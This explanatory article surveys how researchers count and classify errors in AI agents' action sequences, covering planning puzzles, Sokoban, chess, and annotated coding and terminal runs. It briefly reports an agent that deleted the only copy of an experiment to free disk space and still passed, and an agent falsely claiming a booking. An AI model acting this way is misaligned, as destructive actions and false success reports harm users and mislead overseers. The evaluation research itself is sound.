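# Counting and classifying errors in the action sequences of AI agents

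## What a multi-step episode is and what its final score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by acting in an environment, for example by typing commands into a terminal, clicking through a website or moving the pieces of a puzzle. These tasks take many actions, sometimes hundreds, but most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) score each attempt only as solved or not solved. Researchers who study agents' errors use the full record of the attempt. They mark the wrong actions, classify them, and work out how each one affected the rest of the attempt. Their vocabulary comes partly from automated planning, a branch of AI that has studied action sequences since at least the early 1970s, and partly from the recent engineering of language-model agents.

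### States, actions and plans

Suppose a delivery firm serves Lyon, Paris and Lille, which lie in that order along a single road. Its only truck is in Paris, and its only package is in Lyon and must go to a customer in Lille.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the truck's city and the package's location, which is either one of the three cities or the truck, so there are twelve possible states. An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. Loading the package requires the truck and package to be in the same city, and its effect is that the package is in the truck and no longer in the city. The *goal* is a condition on the state, here that the package is in Lille and off the truck. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that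 leads from the starting state to the goal. The shortest plan here has five actions: drive to Lyon, load, drive to Paris, drive to Lille, unload.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) puts the same ideas into symbols. γ(s, a) is the state that action a produces from state s, and it is undefined when the preconditions of a do not hold in s. From a starting state s₀, the actions a₁, …, a_T then produce the states s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). The sequence is a valid plan if γ is defined at every step and the last state, s_T, satisfies the goal. One of the paper's test domains has a load-truck action much like the one above, whose only preconditions are that the package and the truck are both at the location. With rules this explicit, a program can check whether a plan is valid.

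### The agent loop and the scaffold

A language model on its own only turns text or images into more text. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, makes it an agent. At each turn, the scaffold passes the model an *observation*, such as the output of the last command. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, and the scaffold carries out the action and collects the next observation. Each turn is a *step*. An *episode*, or run, is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state until the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches the step limit. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of the episode's steps. The practice of alternating written reasoning with actions comes largely from ReAct, a 2023 method. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) credits ReAct with pioneering the use of feedback from the environment to adjust plans along the way.

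In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,518 trajectories of up to 200 steps. The trajectories averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software projects, and 33 on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line.

An observation rarely shows the whole state. A command that prints nothing may have changed a dozen files, and the model can infer which ones only from the history of the episode so far, h_t = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. Using that history to keep a correct account of the world is called *state tracking*. For example, an agent that loses track of where its truck is may try to load packages in the wrong city.

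The scaffold also affects the errors an agent makes. Its designers choose whether a forbidden action returns a helpful message, returns a bare refusal or ends the episode, and how much of the history the model can see. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. An error count therefore describes both, and the same model can have a different count in another scaffold.

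### Writing out a plan and playing it step by step

Researchers test planning in two formats. In a whole-plan test, the model reads the task and writes every action in one response. In an interactive test, it names an action, sees what happens and then chooses the next. Engineers call the first format open-loop and the second closed-loop. The prompts for the two can differ only slightly in wording. In *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023), one prompt asks for step-by-step instructions with each step on a new line, and another asks for "only one single step at a time". *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an open-loop agent as one that fixes its actions from the first observation o₀ alone, and a closed-loop agent as one that chooses each action from the history h_t.

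The format determines which errors a researcher can see. A model can recover from an error only if it gets feedback, so if the fourth action of a written plan is impossible, the model has no chance to repair it and the plan is invalid.

On 40 solvable puzzles, the best whole-plan configuration that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, prompted to reason first) solved 31, or 77.5%. The best interactive configuration, also GPT-4o, received feedback as it acted but solved only 16, or 40.0%. They also prove that an interactive agent in their environment can always do at least as well as a whole-plan one, given enough steps, because it can look up the full task description, work out the complete plan privately, and then play it move by move.

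The set-up explains some of this. An invalid action, one that the rules do not allow in the current state, ended the episode at once. After a valid action the environment returned only an acknowledgement, so an agent had to query the environment to see the new state. Agents queried the state before only 7.3% of their actions. The lack of queries cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that writes out a whole plan makes no queries either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately. They also concede that an environment in which an invalid action only produces an error message would favour interactive agents. They deliberately chose older models without training for long reasoning, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems.

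Robot experiments point in the opposite direction. In *VLCP* (2026), a model that takes in images as well as text writes a control program for a robot arm. When the model wrote the program before the arm moved and never revised it, the robot almost never completed its tasks. When the model rewrote the program during the episode in response to new observations, the robot completed 35.1% of the same tasks in the same simulator. A likely reason for the contrast with puzzles is that a puzzle's rules determine the exact result of every move, so a correct plan stays correct, whereas an object in a gripper may end up somewhere the program doesn't account for.

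Newer models have become very good at writing whole plans for puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave several models 360 newly generated tasks from eight planning domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best of three conventional planning programs. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 actions. A model that can do this can plainly handle five-action deliveries. Researchers are now more interested in errors in harder puzzles and in messier settings such as terminals and browsers, but it is still easiest to see what an error is in small cases.

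### Errors and failures

An *error* is a wrong decision at a particular step. A *failure* is an episode that ends without reaching its goal. An episode can succeed despite errors, and it can fail without any errors, or at least without any single error that caused the failure. Three invented runs of the delivery task illustrate this. The agent may take at most eight actions, and an invalid action counts toward that limit without changing the state.

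| Turn | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load package (invalid) | drive to Lyon | load package (invalid) |
| 2 | drive to Lille | load package | load package (invalid) |
| 3 | drive to Paris | drive to Paris | load package (invalid) |
| 4 | drive to Lyon | drive to Lille | load package (invalid) |
| 5 | load package | declare the task finished | load package (invalid) |
| 6 | drive to Paris | | load package (invalid) |
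| 7 | drive to Lille | | load package (invalid) |
| 8 | unload package | | load package (invalid) |
| Score | solved | failed | failed |

Run A earns full marks, although the agent tries to load a package that is in another city and then drives in the wrong direction. That drive is legal but *suboptimal*, meaning it leaves the goal further away than the best available action would. With a limit of seven actions, the same decisions would have led to failure.

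Runs B and C get the same score for nearly opposite reasons. In run B, every action is correct, but the agent stops one action short of the goal, with the package in Lille and still on the truck. The agent in run C keeps trying, but after eight turns it is as far from the goal as it was at the start. Better checking of the final state would fix run B but not run C.

Real models differ in the same way. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked models for whole plans using their simplest prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 5 of the 40 puzzles, and all 35 of its failures involved a forbidden action or an unreadable plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite solved 10, and 8 of its 30 failures were plans that obeyed every rule but missed the goal. The success rates, 12.5% and 25.0%, don't show that Gemini failed in a way GPT-4o-mini did not.

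Runs that solve the task despite containing errors are common outside puzzles too. Rahman and colleagues treat correctness as "local", meaning that annotators judge each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, whatever happens later. Of their 2,518 runs, 343 (14%) solved the task despite containing a step that the annotators had marked as a mistake. In software engineering, such runs made up 44% of solved runs. Another 588 runs (23%) failed although the annotators could find no single decisive mistake, often because problems built up gradually. A method that looks for one decisive mistake will be of little use on those runs.

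Sometimes the error in a solved run matters more than the success. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, finished the build and received a passing score. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. Such cases were rare in the collection. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two AI judges read them, and a pass rate counts all of these runs as successes.

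A final score can also be wrong about the result itself. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when no reservation exists, so Anthropic advises checking the database. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test counted this as a failure. It is therefore worth confirming that a run really failed before looking for the error behind it.

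### Sokoban

The delivery task is forgiving because the truck can always drive back. Much of the research on agents' errors uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which some moves can't be undone. Hiroyuki Imabayashi created this video game in 1981, and its name means "warehouse keeper". The player moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, through a warehouse seen from above. Walking into a box pushes it to the next square if no wall or other box is there. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. The level is complete when every box is on a storage square.

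The state is the position of the player and the boxes, and there are only four actions, but one careless push can make the level unsolvable. A box in a corner stays there because the player cannot get behind it, so unless the corner is a storage square, no sequence of moves can then solve the level. The player may still go on making legal moves for another hundred turns.

Sokoban also remains hard. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in the Spanner domain but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where the best conventional planner solved 22. They observe that language models do particularly well in domains with repetitive patterns of action, and Sokoban levels have few such patterns.

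### What an error analysis asks

An evaluator reading a trajectory wants to know what went wrong, when, whether it could be undone, and why. For the agent with the full disk, the first three questions have short answers. The agent deleted a directory it did not need to delete. It did so in the step after the disk filled up, well before it received the passing score. The experiment could not be recovered because there was no other copy of the data.

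The reason is harder to establish, because the same action can have different causes. The agent in run C may have had the wrong location for the truck, placing it in Lyon. It may have had the right location but not the rule that loading requires the truck and package to be in the same city. Or the scaffold may have answered each attempt with only "error", without explaining the problem. The eight rejected actions look identical in all three cases, but the first calls for a better record of the state, the second for a clearer statement of the rules, and the third for a change to the scaffold, not the model.

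## Counting invalid and wasteful actions when the rules are known

In puzzles and games, the rules are explicit enough for a program to mark each action without human judgement. The evaluator must still decide a few things, such as what happens after a forbidden move, and these decisions can change the count substantially.

### Replaying a plan

Planning researchers usually write rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation from 1998 that lists each action's preconditions and effects. VAL is the standard program for checking PDDL plans. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004).

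VAL replays a plan one action at a time, beginning with the starting state. Before each action, it checks whether the action's preconditions hold in the current state. If they do, VAL updates the state by removing the facts that the action makes false and adding the facts that it makes true. If a precondition does not hold, the plan fails. After the last action, VAL compares the final state with the goal.

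By default, VAL reports only that a plan failed. On request, it also identifies the failing action and lists the facts that would have to change for the action to be possible, but not the actions that would change them. If the delivery agent tries to load the package in Lyon while the truck is in Paris, VAL's advice would be to make "the truck is in Lyon" true. This is obvious in a small task, but Howey and colleagues have in mind cases like a factory machine with a complicated list of preconditions, which fails to start only because nobody has switched it on.

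Validators can have bugs too. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports that VAL could confuse facts about different objects. If an action required a relation between objects named OA and OB, VAL would accept the same relation between O and AOB, apparently because both pairs run together as OAOB. It also sometimes rejected correct plans containing an action with no preconditions. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a replacement and used a theorem prover to show that it matches their formal definition of a valid plan. VAL crashed on 111 of the standard competition tasks they tried, but it gave wrong verdicts only on tasks outside that set, so the risk for ordinary puzzles seems small. VAL remains in wide use. Corrêa and colleagues ran it on every plan their language models wrote and discarded the plans that failed.

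### Valid, successful and optimal plans

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, grade plans by three nested standards:

- A *valid* plan breaks no rules, so every action is allowed in the state where the agent takes it.
- A *successful* plan is valid and reaches the goal.
- An *optimal* plan is successful and uses the fewest possible actions.

A large drop from the valid rate to the successful rate means that the model often follows the rules without reaching the goal. A large drop from the successful rate to the optimal rate means that it often reaches the goal but takes more actions than necessary.

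Papers define "valid" differently. Howey and colleagues call a plan valid only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, while Kumar and Cohen call such a plan successful. The looser sense, in which a valid plan only has to follow the rules, is more convenient for counting errors because it separates breaking a rule from missing the goal. But a high validity rate in this sense can be easy to achieve, since a plan with no actions breaks no rules.

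Longer plans also give an agent more chances to take an illegal action. If each action has a 95% chance of being legal, independently of the others, a ten-action plan is valid only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An agent can therefore produce few valid plans even when a fairly high share of its actions are legal.

An evaluator has to know the length of the shortest plan to call a plan optimal. A simple search can find it on a small grid. Kumar and Cohen solve harder puzzles with Fast Downward, a conventional planner, in a mode that guarantees a shortest plan. If Fast Downward takes more than 60 seconds on a problem, they leave that problem out of the optimality figures. Many evaluators, including Corrêa and colleagues, avoid the need for a shortest plan by accepting any plan that works, however long.

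### The first inapplicable action

Let A(s) be the set of actions that the rules allow in state s. In a plan a₁, …, a_n, the first inapplicable action is the one at position

i* = min { i : a_i ∉ A(s_{i−1}) },

where s_{i−1} is the state just before action a_i. The program replays the plan and stops at the first action that isn't in the allowed set. If there is no such action, the plan is valid.

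If the evaluator only replays the plan on paper, no action after position i* can be judged independently. Suppose the third move of a written plan is "east", into a wall, and the fourth is "north". The rules give no state after the third move. The evaluator could assume that the agent stayed where it was, or that it went through the wall, as the plan seems to require. North may be open from one of those squares and closed from the other, so whether the fourth move is valid depends on the assumption. A count of all later "errors" therefore partly reflects that assumption.

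An interactive run doesn't have this problem, because the environment puts the agent in a definite state after each attempt, even a forbidden one. The evaluator can then check every later action against the rules, although the first error may still cause some of the later ones.

### Correcting the first error

Kumar and Cohen used the first inapplicable action to improve models as well as to grade them. In their simplest test, a wall with one doorway divides an 8×8 grid into two rooms. The agent starts in one room and its goal is in the other, usually 8 to 12 moves away. The model, DeepSeek V3 from 2024, received the rules and a drawing of the grid and had to write out the whole route.

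With instructions alone (a "zero-shot" prompt), 16% of its plans were valid, but none reached the goal.

The remedy starts with a prompt that asks the model to write its reasoning like a log printed by a computer program, including a list of the moves it thinks are allowed from each square. On practice problems, a checker finds the first forbidden move and looks up the correct list for that square. The researchers add that list to the prompt as a one-line example, such as one stating that only north and south are allowed from square (3,4). In the grid tasks, they also add a correction for the first legal but wasteful move if it comes before any forbidden one. After 60 practice problems, they stop changing the prompt and test the model on 100 new problems without the checker.

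| Method on the 8×8 grid | Valid | Successful | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of the other methods (a vote among five attempts) | 59% | 45% | 43% |
| New prompt format, no corrections | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| New prompt format, with corrections from 60 problems | 89% | 89% | 77% |

The new format alone raised validity from 16% to 40%, and adding corrections raised it to 89%. With the corrections, every valid plan also reached the goal, so the remaining failures on this grid all came from broken rules. On harder puzzles, valid plans didn't always reach the goal. In Sokoban with one box, the same method produced valid plans 46% of the time and successful ones only 20% of the time.

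In another experiment, they tested whether the first error deserves special attention. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 corrections chosen in different ways and ran it on 10×10 mazes, with and without a drawing of the maze.

| Source of the corrections | Successful, with drawing | Successful, without drawing |
|---|---|---|
| First error in each plan | 57% | 30% |
| All errors | 56% | 28% |
| Last error | 46% | 18% |
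| Correct examples from random states | 51% | 8% |

Correcting all the errors was no better than correcting the first, which fits the idea that later errors in a written plan add little information. Differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful with 100 problems per condition, but the advantage over correcting the last error is larger and appears in both columns.

The poor starting scores are little guide to how current models perform, because the best now rival conventional planners on much larger puzzles. The method also helped a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising the share of mazes it solved from 10% to 76%.

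### The cost of a suboptimal action

A legal action can still waste time. Let d(s) be the smallest number of actions that leads from state s to the goal. If an action takes the agent from s to s′, its cost in wasted actions is

c = 1 + d(s′) − d(s).

The 1 counts the action itself. The best available action brings the goal one step closer, so d falls by 1 and no moves are wasted. An action that leaves d unchanged wastes one move. An action that increases d by 1 wastes two, because the agent needs another move to return to the original distance.

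When the costs of a run's actions are summed, the intermediate distances cancel, since each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T actions from s₀ to s_T, the total is T + d(s_T) − d(s₀). If the run reaches the goal, d(s_T) is 0 and the total is T − d(s₀), the number of actions beyond the minimum. In run A of the delivery task, the agent used eight turns when five would have been enough, so the total is 3. The rejected attempt to load the package added 1, the drive in the wrong direction added 2, and the other actions added 0.

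Some mistakes add many more than 2 moves. A Sokoban player who pushes a box one square too far may have to walk around it to push it back. A push that makes the level unsolvable counts as adding infinitely many moves, because no sequence of moves can then reach the goal. Such pushes need a separate count, since a single one would make the average infinite.

The distance measure gives equally good routes the same score. If the evaluator instead compares the agent's moves with one reference solution, a different route of the same length looks like a series of errors. Chess puzzles often use a reference solution. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) counts a puzzle as solved only if every move matches the stored answer. That is reasonable where there is only one good move, but not for a walk across an open room, where several routes can be equally short.

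In a full game of chess there is no fixed distance to the goal, because it depends on the opponent's moves. Liu and colleagues use the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then measure how far the model's choice lies above or below the average of all legal moves, as a fraction of that average. An illegal move counts as a winning chance of zero, so it scores −1, the same as a legal move that loses for certain. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show whether the model broke the rules or played a bad legal move.

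The distance d also assumes complete knowledge of the puzzle, so the measure is fairest when the agent can see all of it. An agent that can see only part of a maze may sensibly explore a corridor that turns out to be a dead end. Each step into the corridor counts as wasteful, although exploring it was not an error given what the agent knew.

### What happens after an invalid action

Designers of interactive tests deal with invalid actions in four main ways.

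The strictest way to handle an invalid action is to end the episode, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did in their puzzles. This treats an interactive run like a written plan and is simple to apply. But it gives the same result for an agent that would make one invalid action as for one that would make a hundred, and it leaves no record of what the agent would have done next.

The environment can instead ignore the action, count it as a turn and continue, as in the delivery task. The evaluator then gets a full record, including any recovery, but an agent can use up all its turns repeating one forbidden action, as in run C.

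A third option is to reject the action and let the agent try again within the same turn. This suits board games, where the opponent can't play until the agent has made a legal move.

The last option is to allow retries up to a limit, after which the agent forfeits. Without a limit, a model that never found a legal move would keep the game going forever.

Under any convention that lets the agent try again, the agent may still fail even after a clear message about what went wrong. In one of Kumar and Cohen's comparisons on the 8×8 grid, the model received feedback on which step of its plan was invalid and why, and could then rewrite the plan once. After this, 45% of the plans were still invalid.

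The evaluator also needs a rule for answers that contain no readable action. Before checking routes from the simpler prompting methods, Kumar and Cohen's software looks for a clearly labelled final answer, then for a comma-separated line of moves. If it finds neither, it collects every move mentioned anywhere in the response. This recovers moves from badly formatted answers, but it might also pick up moves that appear in the response only as rejected options.

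### Ten attempts on a grid

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. An agent stands on square (3,1) of a grid, where the first number increases to the east and the second to the north. Its goal is (5,3). Square (4,1), just east of the agent, is a wall, and the other squares are open. The shortest route has four moves, but the agent attempts ten actions. The environment ignores invalid actions and continues.

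| Attempt | Action | Square afterwards | Distance to goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | east (invalid) | (3,1) | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | east (invalid) | (3,1) | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | west | (2,1) | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | west | (1,1) | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | north | (1,2) | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | east | (2,2) | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | east | (3,2) | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | east | (4,2) | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | east | (5,2) | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | north | (5,3) | 0 | 0 |

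Two of the ten attempts were invalid, a rate of 20%. They were consecutive attempts at the same move into the same wall, so they form one *invalid-action event*. The agent executed the other eight moves, four more than necessary. The two moves west were the only suboptimal ones, and each added two moves to the total.

*Path efficiency* is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route. It is 4/8, or 50%, if the evaluator counts only executed moves, and 4/10, or 40%, if the evaluator counts every attempt, including the two blocked by the wall. Both are defensible, but readers can't tell which one was used if a report gives only "path efficiency". The measure applies only to runs that reach the goal.

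The number of invalid-action events shows how often an agent starts taking invalid actions, while the rate of invalid actions also reflects how long it continues. In the delivery task, runs A and C each have one event, but the invalid rate is one in eight for run A and eight in eight for run C, because the agent in run C never stopped trying to load the package.

The same ten attempts give quite different results under the four conventions.

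| After an invalid action | Result | Invalid actions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | failed at attempt 1 | 1 in 1 attempt |
| The environment ignores it and continues | solved in 10 turns | 2 in 10 turns |
| The agent retries within the turn | solved in 8 turns | 2 in 8 turns |
| The agent forfeits after two in a row | failed at attempt 2 | 2 in 2 attempts |

The table takes the agent's actions as given. In a real test, the convention would also affect what the agent did, since an agent that knows a second illegal move will lose the game may check its moves more carefully. An evaluator can rescore an old record under a new convention, but that doesn't show how the agent would have behaved under it.

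### Illegal moves in board games

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, used retries with a forfeit. Language models played noughts and crosses, Connect Four and chess, with a list of the legal moves in the prompt. A model that produced ten illegal moves in a row within one turn lost the game. The researchers reported two rates: the share of games that a model lost in this way, and the number of illegal moves divided by the number of turns. The chess results for some of the models, all of them now old, were as follows. (The original table labels the figures as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions, so they appear here multiplied by 100.)

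| Model | Games lost through illegal moves | Illegal moves per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.2% | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.9% | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.9% | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 4.5 |
| o1-preview | 0% | 0.0 |

Qwen and Haiku forfeited about equally often, though Qwen made illegal moves about fifteen times as often. Yao and colleagues take a high rate of illegal moves with few forfeits as a sign that a model is good at correcting itself. They may be right, but few forfeits are weak evidence that a model learned anything from the rejections, because it gets ten tries each turn. A model that ignored every rejection and guessed again, with half its guesses illegal, would fail all ten on only about one turn in a thousand.

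Qwen forfeited 6.9% of its games by making ten illegal attempts in a row, so its illegal moves must have come in clusters. If a quarter of its attempts had been illegal, each independently of the last, such a run would have come up about once in a million turns. Qwen may have kept repeating a rejected move, or some positions may have been much harder than others, such as those where the king is in check and few moves are legal.

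Haiku's illegal moves were rarer but probably even more concentrated. It lost 5.3% of its games to streaks of ten illegal moves, which averages about 0.5 illegal moves per game. If its games lasted around 40 turns, it made about 0.7 illegal moves per game in total, so most of them came in these streaks. All these forfeit rates are based on small samples. Each model played 52 chess games against other models and some more against a chess program, so Haiku's rate reflects only a few lost games.

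Models sometimes make illegal moves even when the prompt lists the legal ones. In *ChessArena*, Liu and colleagues found that several models given such a list had illegal-move rates above 5%. A few models did worse than a player that picked legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce a legal move. When the prompt lists the legal moves, the more likely explanation for an illegal move is a copying or formatting failure. Without the list, an illegal move may also mean that the model has lost track of the board.

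### How early agent benchmarks recorded invalid actions

The first broad benchmarks for language-model agents recorded invalid actions more coarsely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database and an online shop, and gave each episode one of five labels for how it ended:

- *Complete*: the episode ended normally.
- *Invalid Format*: the agent didn't follow the required form of answer.
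- *Invalid Action*: the form was right, but the environment didn't allow the action.
- *Task Limit Exceeded*: the agent ran out of turns or kept repeating itself.
- *Context Limit Exceeded*: the history became too long for the model to read.

Distinguishing bad formats from bad actions is useful because a clearer prompt may fix a formatting problem. But one label per episode doesn't show how many invalid actions there were or when they began. An agent that repeats the same mistake until its turns run out can be labelled Task Limit Exceeded, just like an agent that was slowly making progress. Later benchmarks have kept this approach. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) sorts its failures into wrong final answers, answers the agent never submitted, format violations and overlong histories, with no separate class for invalid actions.

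*AgentBoard* (2024) added two measures to the success rate. *Grounding accuracy* is the share of an agent's actions that are valid, and *progress rate* gives partial credit for how far the agent got. Progress rate can reverse a ranking based on success rate. In tasks that required software tools, the model CodeLlama-34b often failed to issue the "finish" action at the end, and it had a lower success rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b but a higher progress rate. In the delivery task, run B would also earn most of the progress credit, since it ended one action short of the goal.

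## Finding the errors when there is no rulebook or solver

When an agent is trying to fix a bug in a software project, an evaluator can't compute the set of allowed actions A(s) or the distance to the goal d(s). The agent can try almost any command in the terminal, and many different patches may pass the same tests. Someone therefore has to read the trajectory and judge each step.

### A definition that needs no solver

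Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error when it meets three conditions:

- It is a state-changing decision, meaning that the agent commits to a thought or an action and does more than read from the environment.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Annotators judge only the agent's thought and action, never the environment's response. Opening the wrong file is therefore not an error, because reading changes nothing, but editing the wrong file can be. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), a study of failed coding runs, has a similar rule for its annotators. An agent may consider several explanations for a bug, some of them wrong, and makes an error only if it settles on a wrong one.

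The third condition means that the step takes the agent in the wrong direction, much like a suboptimal move in a puzzle, except that no program can measure how far off it is. It can't mean that the task has become unsolvable, since some runs succeed despite an error.

Because this condition ties errors to the task, the labels can miss harm that doesn't hinder it. In a separate safety audit of the same runs, an AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files and deleted data. Of these, 54% had been labeled as correct steps. For example, the agent that deleted an experiment to free disk space went on to finish its build.

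### Hindsight or the evidence of the moment

Suppose a project's installation guide lists version 2 of a library. The agent installs it, and thirty steps later the tests fail because the code needs version 3. The installation caused the failure, but it was a sensible decision given the evidence the agent had at the time. The agent's first error may have come later, perhaps when it ignored a warning about the version.

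The better standard depends on the purpose. A measure of an agent's judgement should use only the evidence the agent had, because hindsight would count bad luck as error. Hindsight may be more useful for repairing the system, because it shows that the guide was outdated.

Wang, Xie and Huo label the earliest decisive step in a failed run. A step is decisive if replacing it, while keeping everything before it, would have turned the failure into a success. Taken literally, this definition would often select step 1, because a good enough first move could make almost any failed run succeed. Annotators therefore also have to judge that the original step was wrong.

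To check their labels, they took 30 failed runs, replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue. All 30 succeeded, which is good evidence that the marked steps mattered. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group of plain reruns, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. The agent also had help in these runs, since the better diagnosis or edit came from a person who had read the whole failed run.

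The step labeled as the error can change a lot depending on the definition used. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the earliest step where something went wrong that later led to the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, this step came before the one that human annotators had marked as decisive in an earlier study. An AI model chose the earlier steps, so its mistakes may explain some of the difference, but even perfect annotators would get different answers from the two definitions.

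The standards are also easy to mix. Rahman and colleagues prompt AI judges to find a step that was wrong on the evidence available and that also contributed directly to a wrong outcome. A judge can tell whether a step contributed to the outcome only from the rest of the run.

### Failures that the agent did not cause

Before looking for an agent's error, an evaluator should check that the agent made one. *Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, separates coding agents' limitations from task defects such as ambiguous instructions, broken environments and "flaky" tests that pass or fail unpredictably.

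Such defects can be common. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 candidate runs for their benchmark, RootSE. They removed 88 because the task description was ambiguous and another 48 because the tests checked requirements missing from the description. Together these made up 27% of the pool.

The scaffold can also cause errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter shut down the directing agent, and the scaffold then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Examining the agents' reasoning would not reveal the cause of that answer.

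### One error or many

In a puzzle, repeated attempts at the same forbidden move form one invalid-action event. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) similarly groups errors of other kinds into *error events*. An error and all the failed attempts that follow it belong to the same event until the agent recovers. If the same error returns after a confirmed recovery, a new event begins.

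In one of their examples, an agent searching for a flight clicks the browser's address bar at step 3 when it means to click the departure field. At step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, into the address bar. It notices the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's website at step 8 to resume the search. The wrong click and misplaced typing are two wrong steps but one event, which begins at step 3.

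For each event, annotators note when the error began, when the agent recognised it (if the record shows this) and when it recovered. They also write down in advance what observable result would count as recovery, such as "SEA" appearing in the departure field in the flight example. Without this, they could disagree about whether a fourth attempt belongs to the old event or starts a new one.

The totals depend heavily on whether a study counts error events or wrong steps. Duan and colleagues found 1,403 error events in 1,259 browser and desktop runs, or about 1.1 per run. Among the software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues used as training data, those with at least one error averaged 6.4 wrong steps. The tasks and models also differ, so the figures don't show that terminal agents make six times as many mistakes.

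### Where an error begins and where it shows

The first visible problem in a run can come long after the error that caused it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside a software repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command left the agent outside the repository and printed nothing. Since a successful move also prints nothing, the agent assumed it was in the right place and built the whole site in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

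An evaluator who looked only for error messages would place the error at step 23, although the command there was reasonable. Zhao and colleagues place the decisive error at step 2. They label in hindsight, and an annotator who used only the evidence available at the time might choose a slightly later step, where the agent started building without checking which directory it was in.

Errors typically become visible long after they occur. Across 1,184 failed terminal runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first visible sign came at about step 16. The same study marks a third point, lock-in, after which no correct recovery was observed.

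The later steps also tend to look worse than the error itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". In one of its examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes a browser agent to an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps on failed attempts to get back. A method that scores each step separately will probably pick one of those conspicuous failures as the error instead of the ordinary-looking click.

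### Drafting, checking and settling disagreements

Long trajectories take a lot of work to read, so many research teams use a model to draft the labels. Zhao and colleagues had 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently read each failed run, checked the evidence and decided on the labels. They settled disagreements by discussion.

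Duan and colleagues had two models draft labels independently, and three researchers checked every label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the entire run and relabelled it together. This directs human effort to the hard cases, but reviewers working from the drafts can also miss an error that both models missed.

Rahman and colleagues assembled 1,851 terminal runs, 565 software runs and 102 runs on biological data analysis. The terminal and software runs came from existing datasets, and the team checked and standardised the labels for every step. They generated the science runs themselves and marked only the first mistake in each. Two annotators independently located the first mistake in every run, a third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. (Zhao and colleagues took most of their runs from one of the same datasets, so similar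 findings in the two studies are not fully independent.)

A draft saves time but may influence the people checking it. The annotation software that Rahman and colleagues show for the science runs displays suggestions from AI judges next to the trajectory, with instructions to verify every step independently. Two annotators who see the same wrong suggestion may both accept it, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

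### What a kappa of 0.77 means

Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

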